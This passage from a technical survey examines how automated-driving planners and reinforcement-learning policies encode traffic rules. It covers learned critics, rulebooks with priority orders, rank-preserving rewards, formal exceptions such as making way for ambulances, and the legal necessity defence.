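Huang and colleagues trained the critic on 100 highD scenarios, adding a no-overtaking sign to each. They trained separately for each of three rules: safe distance (R_G1), driving faster than traffic on the left (R_I2) and the no-overtaking sign (R_I6). They judged the critics by *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to that of the actual returns. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The score for the safe-distance rule was about 0.9.

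For the no-overtaking sign, the value map begins to change about 70 m before the sign instead of 50 m. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), this gives a vehicle 2.8 seconds before it reaches the sign instead of two. The critic therefore lets the planner account for the sign 20 m, or 0.8 seconds, beyond its horizon. This may be enough for a vehicle to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre that it has just begun, but a car beside a long truck would probably need more time to drop back and change lanes.

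The preprint shows value maps and learning curves but no violation rates, with or without the critic. The high explained variance measures only how well the critic predicts. A critic could predict every violation correctly while the planner kept committing them, because other cost terms were larger or no legal trajectory was left. Running the same planner on the same scenarios with and without the critic, and counting the violations, would show whether the critic reduces them.

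Training each rule separately also leaves open how the rules interact. A planner on a real motorway must follow all three at once, and adding up three critics would bring back the problem of choosing weights, this time among the rules. One response is to use rewards that preserve an order of priority.

### Why a good reward does not give a guarantee

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 from their reward machine satisfies the specification with probability 1. A badly chosen fixed penalty lacks this guarantee. The proof doesn't guarantee, however, that training will find such a policy. They estimate satisfaction from 100 test runs at a time, and even if all 100 comply, the true violation rate could be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A policy that complies in every test run may also encounter traffic that was absent from both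 training and testing.

In the ship experiment, a penalty for breaking rules reduced violations only slightly in the constructed encounters, although a reward based on the formulas might have done more. Peiss and colleagues themselves describe penalties as "not provably safe". Althoff and colleagues want formal methods to ensure compliance, which they consider necessary for public trust.

A reward can still teach a policy things that a safety layer cannot, such as keeping a larger gap or abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre early, so that the layer has less to correct. The layer only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, and a policy that always chooses the permitted action closest to a violation will depend on it constantly. The ship policy that completed its test encounters without a violation had the same reward as the policy that kept breaking the rules, but it also had a safety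 layer.

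## Ordering rules that conflict

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving behind a cyclist at 18 km/h, in a lane with a solid line on its left that continues for another 150 m. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the law requires cars to leave a gap of 1.5 m when passing a cyclist. The lane is 3.5 m wide, the cyclist takes up the rightmost metre, and the car is 1.9 m wide. If the car passes inside the line, it leaves a gap of only 0.6 m. If it leaves the full 1.5 m, it crosses the line by 0.9 m. If it stays behind the cyclist, it takes 30 seconds to cover a stretch that would take 11 at the speed limit.

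Waiting satisfies both traffic rules. But a planner also needs a rule about making progress, because otherwise it could comply by leaving the car parked. No trajectory satisfies all three rules, so the planner has to choose the one that breaks them least, which is the aim of minimum-violation planning. Someone must first define "least" by deciding how to measure each violation and which rules matter more.

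### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, working at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, make both decisions explicit. They define a *rule* as a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x), which is 0 if the outcome complies fully and grows with the violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, so a rule can also measure what happens to other people.

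How a violation is measured matters most when the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring speeding by how long it lasts, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit, instead of recording only whether it occurred. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. They also treat no outcome as infeasible, because the car must choose even when every available outcome is bad.

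A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *pre-order*, a relation that defines which rules rank at least as high as which others. If rule A ranks at least as high as rule B, and B at least as high as rule C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules may share a rank or be unranked relative to each other.

The order of the rules determines an order of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), x does better on some higher-ranked rule r′ (r′(x) < r′(y)). If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is better.

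The table applies this definition to the cyclist. The passing distance has the highest priority in both of the last two columns, which differ only in the order of the other two rules.

| Trajectory | Passing distance: shortfall | Solid line: overlap | Progress: delay | Rank if line is above progress | Rank if progress is above line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 19 s | 1 | 2 |
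| Pass across the line | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pass within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Squeezing past comes last in both cases, although it violates only one rule, because that rule outranks the others. It still comes last if the rulebook does not rank the line rule against the progress rule. Waiting and crossing the line then become incomparable, because each does worse than the other on one rule and no higher-ranked rule decides between them. Censi and colleagues want a specification to leave such choices open where its writers have no view, so that the developer can settle them later.

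A planner needs a way to settle conflicts between rules. If the developer ranks every pair of rules, the result is a *total order*, and the planner can compare plans *lexicographically*. The highest-ranked rule on which two plans differ decides between them, and lower-ranked rules are ignored, just as alphabetical order depends only on the first letter that differs.

### Optimizing one level at a time

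The most direct way to use a total order is to optimize the rules in sequence. The planner first finds the smallest violation of the highest rule. Among the trajectories with that minimum, it then minimizes the violation of the second rule, and it continues down the list. If progress ranks above the line rule, the first round eliminates squeezing past, and the second eliminates waiting because of the delay.

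This takes one optimization per rule, and each one adds a constraint to the next. A designer who only cares whether each rule holds can instead check the combinations of rules that a trajectory could satisfy, starting with the best. But N rules have 2^N combinations, or 4,096 for 12 rules.

In *Rule-Based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used an ordering of rules in a controller that does not use learning. Manas and colleagues describe this ordering as a total order over classes of rules, so any two rules are comparable. When the controller cannot satisfy every rule, it relaxes the lower classes. Its task was easier than a planner's because it tracked a reference trajectory given in advance, as Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*.

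### When a weighted sum fails

Many of the rewards in the previous section combine rules by adding up weighted violations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts these weights among the main problems of current driving rewards and proposes rulebooks as an alternative. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order among the rules only under certain conditions.

Suppose the planner minimizes w times the shortfall in passing distance, in metres, plus the delay in seconds. The smallest difference in distance that matters is 0.01 m, and the delay can reach 20 seconds. For passing distance to always take priority, 0.01 × w must be greater than 20, so w must exceed 2,000. If w is 1,000, the car gives up a centimetre whenever this saves more than 10 seconds.

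The weights grow quickly with the number of rules. Suppose a third rule ranks above the passing distance and its smallest relevant difference is also 0.01. If the shortfall can reach 1.5 m, the weight of the new rule must exceed (2,000 × 1.5 + 20) / 0.01, or 302,000. A learned critic with a 1 percent error in a value of 302,000 is off by about 3,000, so it cannot reliably detect a delay of 20 seconds.

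If differences on the higher rule can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight works. Even with a weight of one million, a difference of a hundredth of a millimetre adds only 10 to the sum, and a delay of 20 seconds outweighs it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* cites a result from mathematical economics that, in general, no single score, however complicated its formula, can represent a lexicographic order over continuous quantities. Every value of the higher rule would need its own interval of scores to hold the possible values of the lower rule. The number line can hold only countably many separate intervals, but a continuous quantity has uncountably many values.

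A designer who wants one score therefore has to reduce the number of values that a violation can take.

### A reward that preserves rank

Veer and colleagues treat each rule as either satisfied or not, and rank trajectories by the set of rules they satisfy. With three rules in order of priority, the best trajectory satisfies all of them, the next best satisfies the first and second, and the third best satisfies the first and third. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule still ranks above one that satisfies only the second and third.

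They call a reward *rank-preserving* if a better rank always earns a higher reward, and they prove that the following one has this property:

R = sum over i from 1 to N of ( a^(N−i+1) · step(ρ_i) + ρ_i/N )

Rule 1 has the highest priority, and ρ_i is the robustness of rule i. The step function is 1 if ρ_i is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The constant a must be greater than 2, and each robustness value must lie between −a/2 and a/2. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01, so three rules are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and the first is worth more than the other two together. The term ρ_i/N adds the average robustness, which separates trajectories of equal rank. It can change the total by at most 2.01, which is too little to reverse the order of two trajectories with different ranks.

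In the cyclist example, when the line rule ranks above progress, waiting earns 8.12 + 4.04 = 12.16 before the robustness term, crossing the line earns 8.12 + 2.01 = 10.13, and squeezing past earns 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. This matches the order in the table. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that uses rulebooks, weights each objective by 2^m, where m is the number of objectives with lower priority. Powers of two are enough to preserve the priorities if each violation counts only as a yes or a no, because each weight is larger than all the lower weights combined. For example, 4 is more than 2 + 1.

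The step function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its gradient cannot guide an optimizer. Veer and colleagues replace it with a steep but smooth curve. The resulting reward still has many local maxima, so they first generate 7,776 rough trajectories from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. They then choose the one with the highest reward and improve it by gradient steps.

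In their simulations, a stationary car blocks the lane. If there is a gap in the left-hand lane, the planner crosses the dashed line. If another car fills the gap, the ego vehicle stops if it is slow enough, violating only the lower-ranked minimum-speed rule. If the ego vehicle is too fast to stop, it crosses the solid line onto the shoulder. The settings were the same in all six scenarios apart from an added stop-sign rule at intersections, and planning took 0.09 to 0.105 seconds on average. The planner knew the future movements of the other cars, which a real vehicle would have to predict.

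The reward depends mainly on which rules hold, and the severity of a violation only breaks ties. This can lead to bad decisions when the car can't avoid breaking the highest-ranked rule. Suppose a collision is unavoidable, and the car can either stay inside the solid line and hit an obstacle at 50 km/h or cross the line and hit it at 10 km/h. If all else is equal, the faster collision ranks higher because the car satisfies one more rule. A rulebook that measures collisions by their energy would rank the slower one higher.

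Veer and colleagues' planner optimizes this reward during the drive, without learning. A learner could train on the same reward, but the proof that it preserves the rule order applies to single trajectories. Reinforcement learning maximizes an average over trajectories, so the order may not hold between policies. With a = 2.01 and the robustness term left out, a policy that always satisfies the highest of three rules and never the others earns 8.12. A policy that always satisfies the two lower rules, and the highest in only half its drives, earns 6.05 + 4.06, or about 10.1, so training would favour it. Even with a = 100, a policy that breaks the highest rule in 1 percent of its drives can still score higher than one that never breaks it.

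Some reward functions also use the rank more loosely. For example, *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the penalties for lower-ranked rules by 0.1 when an obstacle blocks the lane, but the reward is still a weighted sum.

### A planner with graded violations

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* presents a planner that keeps more information about severity and also does not use learning. The proposed system uses this planner when the normal planner and a repair step find no trajectory that satisfies every specification. A human operator or a verification program should then approve the result, and if neither does, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

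The planner calculates the robustness of each STL formula and counts only the negative part as a violation. It then sorts the violation into one of a fixed number of intervals, with 0 for full compliance. The paper illustrates this with a broken-down car that blocks the lane. Collision avoidance has two possible values (0 and 1), progress has seven and staying in the lane has four. In binary notation, they need one, three and two digits. Writing the digits one after another, with the highest rule first, gives a single number:

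score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A trajectory that passes the obstacle and returns to its lane has the values 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 5. One that passes but doesn't return to its lane scores 6. One that stays in its lane and makes little progress has the values 0, 5 and 0, for a score of 20, and one that collides scores at least 32. The lower rules together always add less to the score than one unit of a higher rule, so the score preserves the lexicographic order of the intervals.

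Standard robustness would give the first two trajectories the same value, because both leave the lane by the same distance at their worst moment. The paper therefore adds the remaining duration of the violation to its size. A designer must still choose one weight, which sets how much the duration counts, but it affects only how violations of each rule are measured, not the priority between rules.

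To find a trajectory with a low score, the planner samples random control inputs, simulates them, and concentrates the next samples around the good ones. It does this 20 times, starting with 1,000 samples per round and ending with 100. It needs no gradients, so the jumps in the score are harmless.

#### The benchmark

The researchers tested the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for motion planners. They ranked 12 specifications, starting with the vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance, followed by making way for an ambulance and keeping a distance from obstacles. Staying in the lane is sixth, right of way at intersections seventh, and keeping to the schedule last. The first two count only as satisfied or violated, and each of the others has 31 levels of violation.

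For comparison, the researchers used the same sampling method to optimize one level at a time. This level-by-level method found no feasible solution in 51.3 percent of the scenarios, because each round discards every sample that doesn't match the best values for the higher rules, and sometimes no sample is left. In the remaining scenarios, the two approaches found almost equally good solutions, but the level-by-level method took 4.9 seconds on average and the single score 0.38 seconds. Against five other optimization methods, the planner achieved an equal or lower score in 74 to 93 percent of the scenarios.

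Even 0.38 seconds is slow for the vehicle in the paper's intersection example, which replans every 0.2 seconds. There, the car waits to turn left, moves right to let an ambulance pass, returns to its lane, and brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in. The paper describes this behaviour as reasonable.

It does not report a compliance rate for the 1,750 scenarios. The results show that the planner can optimize a given order quickly, but not how often the vehicle broke each rule or whether it broke any rule unnecessarily.

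### Who sets the order

The 12 specifications draw on earlier formalizations of German traffic law, but the paper doesn't give a legal reason for their order. Some consequences of that order are debatable. For example, staying in the lane ranks above right of way, so a vehicle that can yield to a driver who has right of way only by leaving its lane will stay in the lane and not yield, provided that this violates no higher rule.

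Traffic regulations often give little help in ordering conflicting rules. The earlier study found that even the collision regulations for ships don't specify which duty comes first when a third vessel is involved. Veer and colleagues rank the solid line above the dashed line, which is easy to defend because it follows common traffic laws. The law offers less guidance on whether a solid line matters more than a stop sign, which they also have to decide for their intersection rule list.

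In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, the order of the rules changed how a test car responded to an unavoidable collision. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead of the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

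The second order accepts a faster collision to avoid being at fault. A manufacturer has a financial interest in this order, and the people in the other cars may disagree with it. Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers would then decide the rest.

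Their method supports this division of work. A manufacturer can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses the original rulebook's strict preference between two outcomes, but adding a rule higher up can. A shared international rulebook should therefore contain only rules that belong at the top. If it also covered comfort, the only safe place for a country to add its rule about which side of the road to use would be below comfort, which would be absurd.

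Ordering the rules requires many decisions. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including the duty not to scare farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They considered only the top priority of human safety to be beyond discussion.

Priorities could also come from human driving and people's judgements of it. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some priorities from data, but want people to write the safety rules by hand. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou and colleagues (2021) used rulebooks to model human driving behaviour, and Veer and colleagues take this as a sign that rule hierarchies describe that behaviour well. A researcher could find out how people rank obeying the line against making progress by showing them the cyclist scene and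 asking whether the car should wait or cross the line.

The answers may not follow a strict order, however. The same person might want the car to wait if the delay is three seconds but cross the line if it is three minutes. No fixed ranking fits both answers, because the person is weighing one violation against the other. Popular judgements can also conflict with the law. If most people accept mild speeding to keep up with traffic, a rulebook based on their answers will rank progress above the speed limit. That ranking may predict how people drive, but it gives a manufacturer no legal defence.

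### Small gains that outweigh large losses

Even if everyone agrees on the order of the rules, strict priority lets a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large one on a lower rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* compares two trajectories, one with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower, the other with 3.006 and 2. The first ranks higher because of the 0.001 difference. In the cyclist example, a planner would accept any delay to increase an already insufficient gap by a millimetre.

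Learned estimates make this worse. Suppose a planner uses a separate critic for each traffic rule, like those Huang and colleagues trained, and applies the critics in order of priority. Neural networks hardly ever give two trajectories exactly the same value, so the first critic would nearly always leave a single trajectory, and the lower-priority rules would have no influence. The choice could then depend entirely on the first critic's estimation errors.

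A planner can ignore small differences, but a simple tolerance can make the ranking circular. Suppose the planner ignores differences in passing distance of up to 5 cm, and three trajectories fall short of the required distance by 0, 4 and 8 cm, with delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The second ranks above the first because their distances count as equal and it is faster. The third ranks above the second for the same reason. But the first ranks above the third because their distances differ by more than 5 cm, so no trajectory is best.

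Fixed intervals avoid the circle because each trajectory belongs to exactly one interval. The 2026 planner uses them for this purpose as well as for its score. In the paper's example, a designer might treat speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h as equivalent, while 10 km/h is clearly worse. Using more intervals brought the solutions closer to those of the strict order in 10,000 simple test problems, but it also allows smaller gains on a high rule to outweigh large losses below it again.

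Intervals also separate nearly equal shortfalls at their boundaries. If one ends at 5 cm, shortfalls of 4.9 and 5.1 cm count as different, although 0.1 and 4.9 cm count as equal. The 2026 planner gives full compliance its own value, so a gap that is a millimetre too small is still worse than a legal one, regardless of delay. This may be right for a statutory distance, because the law sets that limit, but it is harder to defend for a threshold that an engineer chose.

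Collision risk needs a tolerance for another reason. If the highest-priority rule measured the probability of a collision, strict priority would keep the car parked, because every metre of driving would increase that probability slightly. Someone therefore has to decide what level of risk to treat as zero. Veer and colleagues avoid this decision by assuming known trajectories, and leave uncertain predictions to future work.

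Another reply is to group rules of similar importance and allow trade-offs within each group. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum. They tested this with a car that had to change lanes before an intersection with a stationary vehicle in the way. One rule penalized changing lanes close to the intersection and the other sharp turns, and the planned path depended on their relative weights. Xiao and colleagues' controller also weighted the rules within each class.

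This limits trade-offs to violations that designers consider comparable, so no amount of comfort can compensate for an injury. But it brings back the weights that the rulebook was meant to replace. About 200 rules in a dozen groups is an average of 16 or 17 per group, and someone still has to choose a weight for each rule.

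## When breaking a rule is permitted or justified

A rulebook determines which rule a planner breaks when it cannot satisfy them all, but it does not affect whether the manoeuvre is legal. If the manufacturer ranks progress above the solid line, the car in the cyclist example crosses the line, and the police may still issue a fine. The outcome depends on whether the law makes an exception for the situation or, if not, whether a court would accept a defence.

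An *exception* is part of the law itself. It says that a rule does not apply in a certain situation or that another rule replaces it, so a driver who follows the exception breaks no rule. A *justified breach* is conduct that the traffic code forbids but a court accepts under a general legal principle. The main one is *necessity*, which covers a person who breaks a rule because there is no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm.

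Legislatures write exceptions in advance, often with conditions. The text of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) published by juris, a legal information service, lets some vehicles drive on snow and ice without winter tyres. The driver must first check whether the trip is necessary because no other transport reaches the destination, and must keep a specified distance while driving. A formula for this exception has to add these duties as well as remove the duty to fit winter tyres. The legal justification of necessity does not list in advance the situations it covers, and courts apply it after the event.

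Research on driving policies often fails to distinguish actions that traffic rules permit from justified breaches of those rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023) groups emergency vehicles, roadworks, pedestrians and sudden evasive manoeuvres together as exceptions. But a driver who follows temporary signs at roadworks breaks no rule, and one who yields at a crosswalk is obeying an ordinary rule. Swerving out of the lane to save a pedestrian may be a justified breach. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes a system that logs a manoeuvre as breaking a rule but legally permissible under an emergency exception. The survey also suggests that ranking an ethical rule above a legal one in effect creates an exception to the legal rule, but a manufacturer that programs this ranking does not change the traffic code.

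When an exception to a traffic rule applies, a monitor should count no violation and the reward should include no penalty. If a breach is justified but no exception applies, the monitor should still record the violation, along with the evidence that the vehicle had no alternative, because someone may have to defend the decision in court.

### Exceptions inside a formula

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023), define an exception as a case where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, and a violation as a case where someone disobeys the rule. They add exceptions to existing MTL formulas as extra branches, so a developer can extend a rule without rewriting it. Their main example begins with the duty to stop at a red light:

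G( *at intersection*(ego) ∧ *at red light*(ego) → *stopped at line*(ego) )

Here *stopped at line* abbreviates two conditions. The stop line must be within 1 m in the same lane, and the ego vehicle's speed must not exceed 0.1 m/s. The exception covers an ambulance or other priority vehicle that comes up from behind:

G( *at intersection*(ego) ∧ *at red light*(ego) → *stopped at line*(ego) ∨ ( *priority vehicle behind*(ego) ∧ *past stop line*(ego) ) )

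A car now satisfies the formula whether it crosses the line to let the ambulance through or stays where it is, because "or" requires only one of the two branches to be true. Manas and Paschke treat staying put as a violation, since the ego vehicle has to give way, and they built a test scenario in which the ambulance then hits it. The printed formula cannot detect that violation because it only permits the car to cross the line, whereas the law they have in mind requires it to clear the way. That duty needs its own formula, such as one that requires the ego vehicle to be out of the ambulance's path within a few seconds if it can move safely.

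| Rule, with a red light ahead and an ambulance behind | Staying at the line | Crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at red, no exception | Complies | Violates |
| Exception as an alternative branch | Complies | Complies |
| Separate duty to make way | Violates | Complies |

Rewarding a learner for satisfying the middle version gives it no incentive to make way. If it is also rewarded for progress, it has an incentive to cross the line and keep going, because *past stop line* stays true however far the car drives beyond it. Manas and Paschke also left the blue light and siren out of the formula for brevity, and they note that an implementation may need that condition.

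The legal provisions cited for letting cars cross a red light to make way for an ambulance are Article 34 of the Vienna Convention and § 35(5a) StVO. The German provision exempts the ambulance, but not the cars in front of it, from the traffic rules. Other road users' duty to clear the way is in § 38(1) StVO, which does not mention red lights. Even this textbook exception depends on how courts reconcile that duty with the duty to stop at a red light.

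Manas and Paschke tested only two situations, the ambulance at the red light and a pedestrian on a crossing while the car has a green light. For each, they used a CommonRoad scenario in which the ego vehicle handled the exception correctly and a copy in which they had altered the vehicle's path. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average. They consider this possibly too slow for use during driving and suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or pedestrian is present. They assumed that the system recognizes the exceptional situation correctly.

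### The blocked-lane experiment

Bogdoll and colleagues trained policies for situations in which an object blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so the vehicle must either stop or break a traffic rule by crossing a solid line. They created 1,000 such scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an 80 m stretch of road, and used 800 for training.

The policy's input is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels that shows the road, the obstacle, the ego vehicle and its planned path from above. The researchers compared two learning algorithms. Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, learns the value of actions directly from experience. DreamerV3 also learns a model of how the environment changes, and trains its policy on sequences that this model generates.

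Bogdoll and colleagues also compared two kinds of action. In the baseline, the policy controls the vehicle by choosing one of three accelerations and one of three steering rates. In the other, it chooses a trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows. A trajectory normally has a target speed, a duration and a sideways offset from the reference path, but they fixed the speed and duration, so the policy chooses only the offset.

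Three rules enter the reward:

- G(*no collision*)
- G(*in lane*)
- G(*on road*)

A trajectory scores −1 for a rule if it violates that rule at any point, and 0 otherwise. For the lane and road rules, the reward multiplies this score by the distance travelled in the step, so the penalty grows with every metre. When the ego vehicle approaches the obstacle, a coefficient reduces both penalties to a tenth, while the collision penalty stays the same. The policy earns 60 points for reaching the end of the stretch in the correct lateral position and 10 for reaching it in any other position. It loses points for driving below 10 km/h or above 50 km/h.

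Training lasted 40,000 steps. The first 3,000 used a simple urban environment without blocked lanes, so that the policy could learn ordinary driving before it encountered situations that require an exception to the traffic rules.

#### Results

Bogdoll and colleagues measured how far the vehicle got and scored each run 1 for finishing in the correct position, 0.5 for covering the distance but ending in the wrong lateral position, and 0 otherwise. With direct control, neither Rainbow nor DreamerV3 handled the scenarios well, and reducing the penalties made no clear difference. The researchers then continued with DreamerV3 alone, which learned faster and scored higher on both measures when it chose trajectories instead. Reducing the penalties near the obstacle improved the trajectory version further, but its success rate stayed below 100 percent.

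In most of the failures, the vehicle returned to its lane too early. The reward may contribute to this, because it still penalizes every metre in the opposite lane, but the paper does not test the cause.

The choice of actions probably explains much of the result. A policy with direct control has to coordinate speed and steering over many steps, whereas the trajectory policy only has to choose when to move sideways and how far. The rule check also covers only the vehicle's current state with direct control, but the whole planned path with trajectories, so the trajectory policy receives the penalty when it chooses the path.

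#### Exception or discount

Because its speed is fixed, the trajectory policy also cannot stop. It can only leave its lane or hit the obstacle, so the trajectory experiment does not show whether a policy can judge when to wait and when to cross.

Even if a policy could stop, the reward would do little to encourage stopping. Suppose passing the obstacle requires 20 m outside the lane, the lane penalty is one point per metre, and later rewards count in full. Passing earns 60 − 20 = 40 points without the reduction and 60 − 2 = 58 with it. A stationary car earns nothing. It also avoids the penalty for driving too slowly, because the reward multiplies that penalty by the distance travelled. Crossing the line therefore earns more than stopping, with or without the exception. The paper does not report how the lane penalty is scaled, but the trajectory policy learned to pass obstacles at the full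 penalty.

Two further comparisons would show whether the policy learned an exception. The first would test a policy whose lane penalty is a tenth everywhere. If it performed equally well, the benefit would come from the lower penalty and not from awareness of the situation. The second would test the policy in scenarios where crossing is illegal. A queue at a red light, for example, also blocks the lane, and from above it can look like a line of parked vehicles. The published scores are higher when the vehicle gets past the obstacle, but they do not count unnecessary crossings.

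During training, the simulator's ground truth determines when the reduced penalties apply. The finished policy doesn't receive this information and has to infer the situation from the image. No separate component checks whether an exception applies before the car crosses the line. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest replacing the ground truth with an independent recognition module. This module would have to distinguish a broken-down car from one waiting to turn, and its errors would lead to wrong judgments about whether the law allows an exception.

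The reduced penalty is also hard to interpret legally. The penalty should be zero if the law permits the crossing, and otherwise the designer has cut the penalty for a violation to a tenth. A designer may want a small penalty to keep the vehicle from lingering in the opposite lane, but that is a safety preference and can have its own term in the reward. The reduction also applies to leaving the road, so the vehicle receives a lower penalty for driving around the obstacle on the pavement, which the solid-line exception would not cover.

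Bogdoll and colleagues cite a driving-licence website for the exception that would let drivers cross a solid line when their lane is blocked. Annex 2 to the StVO forbids drivers to cross a solid line even partly (sign 295). An exception for blocked lanes would need support in the statute or in court decisions, and the paper cites neither. Qin, whose thesis is the basis for the paper, writes that the car has to break the lane-keeping rule in the same manoeuvre. If no exception exists, the policy has learned to break the law, and the breach would need to be justified.

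### Necessity as a defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the rule and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. D'Amato and colleagues describe the defence in American law, where its exact form varies from state to state. Florida's standard instructions to juries contain six conditions:

- The defendant reasonably believed that there was an emergency and had not intentionally caused it.
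- The emergency threatened significant harm to the defendant or somebody else.
- The threat was real and imminent.
- The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
- The defendant committed the offence out of necessity to avoid the emergency.
- The harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

D'Amato and colleagues turn these conditions into a principle for automated vehicles. The vehicle may break a provision of the traffic code if doing so is necessary to avoid or reduce an imminent collision, no legal manoeuvre would avoid the collision, the vehicle predicts that following the code would cause more harm, and the manoeuvre does not violate its duty of care to another road user.

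Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h on a country road when a cyclist falls into its lane 45 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs about 57 m to stop, and would hit the cyclist at almost 50 km/h. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, so the car can steer around the cyclist within about 36 m, including the reaction time, but it has to cross a solid line. If the other lane is empty, the principle permits the manoeuvre. If the cyclist had fallen 70 m ahead, the car could have braked in time and would have had to stay in its lane.

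D'Amato and colleagues do not permit the swerve when a car is oncoming, even if it would save a life, because a vehicle may not breach its duty to one person to produce a better result for others. The planner therefore does not have to compare injuries and only has to determine whether a manoeuvre leads to a collision. They also argue that swerving into a lane the vehicle cannot see would count as negligence, because the vehicle has no reasonable estimate of the harm it might cause.

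The proposed principle is narrower than the legal defence because it covers only imminent collisions. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Under the proposed principle, an automated vehicle with a badly injured passenger would keep to the speed limit. Covering only collisions is more practical because a planner can estimate the risk of a collision from positions and speeds, but it has no comparable way of assessing a medical emergency.

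Courts can also create exceptions when they interpret a rule. Texas requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practical". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court explained that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. A developer can therefore encode these two cases as exceptions in Texas. However, the decision binds only courts in that state, and D'Amato and colleagues point out that few traffic violations reach an appeal court.

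### Traffic law as a constraint or a cost

Necessity covers emergencies, but a car stuck behind a double-parked van faces only a delay. Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Autonomes Fahren*, use such cases to ask whether a planner should treat traffic law as a constraint it may never violate or as a cost it weighs against other goals. They observe that city drivers cross into the oncoming lane to pass double-parked vehicles instead of waiting, and they conclude from this and similar habits that human drivers treat most traffic laws as costs.

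They simulated a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane road. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and could not continue, and the car and the obstacle together formed a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When the boundaries were costs, the car drove around the obstacle. They propose treating collision avoidance as a constraint and the other traffic rules as costs, although they find it somewhat unsettling to program a vehicle to bend the law systematically.

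Seven years later, Gerdes co-wrote the paper by D'Amato and colleagues, which takes a stricter position. They find no clear legal defence for violating an unambiguous rule except to avoid a collision, however common the violation is. They also argue from public policy that if automated vehicles follow the code exactly, a legislature can change how the vehicles drive by changing the code, which gives it more direct control than it has over human drivers. In their view, a developer who considers a rule pointless should raise it with regulators. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes worked on the proposal with collaborators at Ford, whose corporate policy is always to follow the law.

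Even under the stricter position, the car may pass the van in some jurisdictions. Some traffic codes prohibit crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would let the vehicle interpret a double-parked van as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. The manoeuvre is then covered by the exception, provided that the vague term "obstruction" includes a double-parked van. Where the code has no such exception, the same manoeuvre is a violation.

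In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians. Mounting the pavement resembles necessity if done to avoid a crash, but not if done to keep traffic moving. Edging forward is a harder case, because it works only if pedestrians believe that the car might not stop.

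In 2020 an expert group of the European Commission recommended that authorities consider revising traffic rules and investigate when automated vehicles might be allowed to break them. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) discuss this recommendation in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They want public authorities to define "ethical goal functions" with input from citizens, and developers to optimize driving for them. They argue against a separate set of traffic rules for automated vehicles. Under their proposal, a public process would set the weights instead of engineers, but the technical problems of weighted rewards would remain.

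### The German minimal-risk rule

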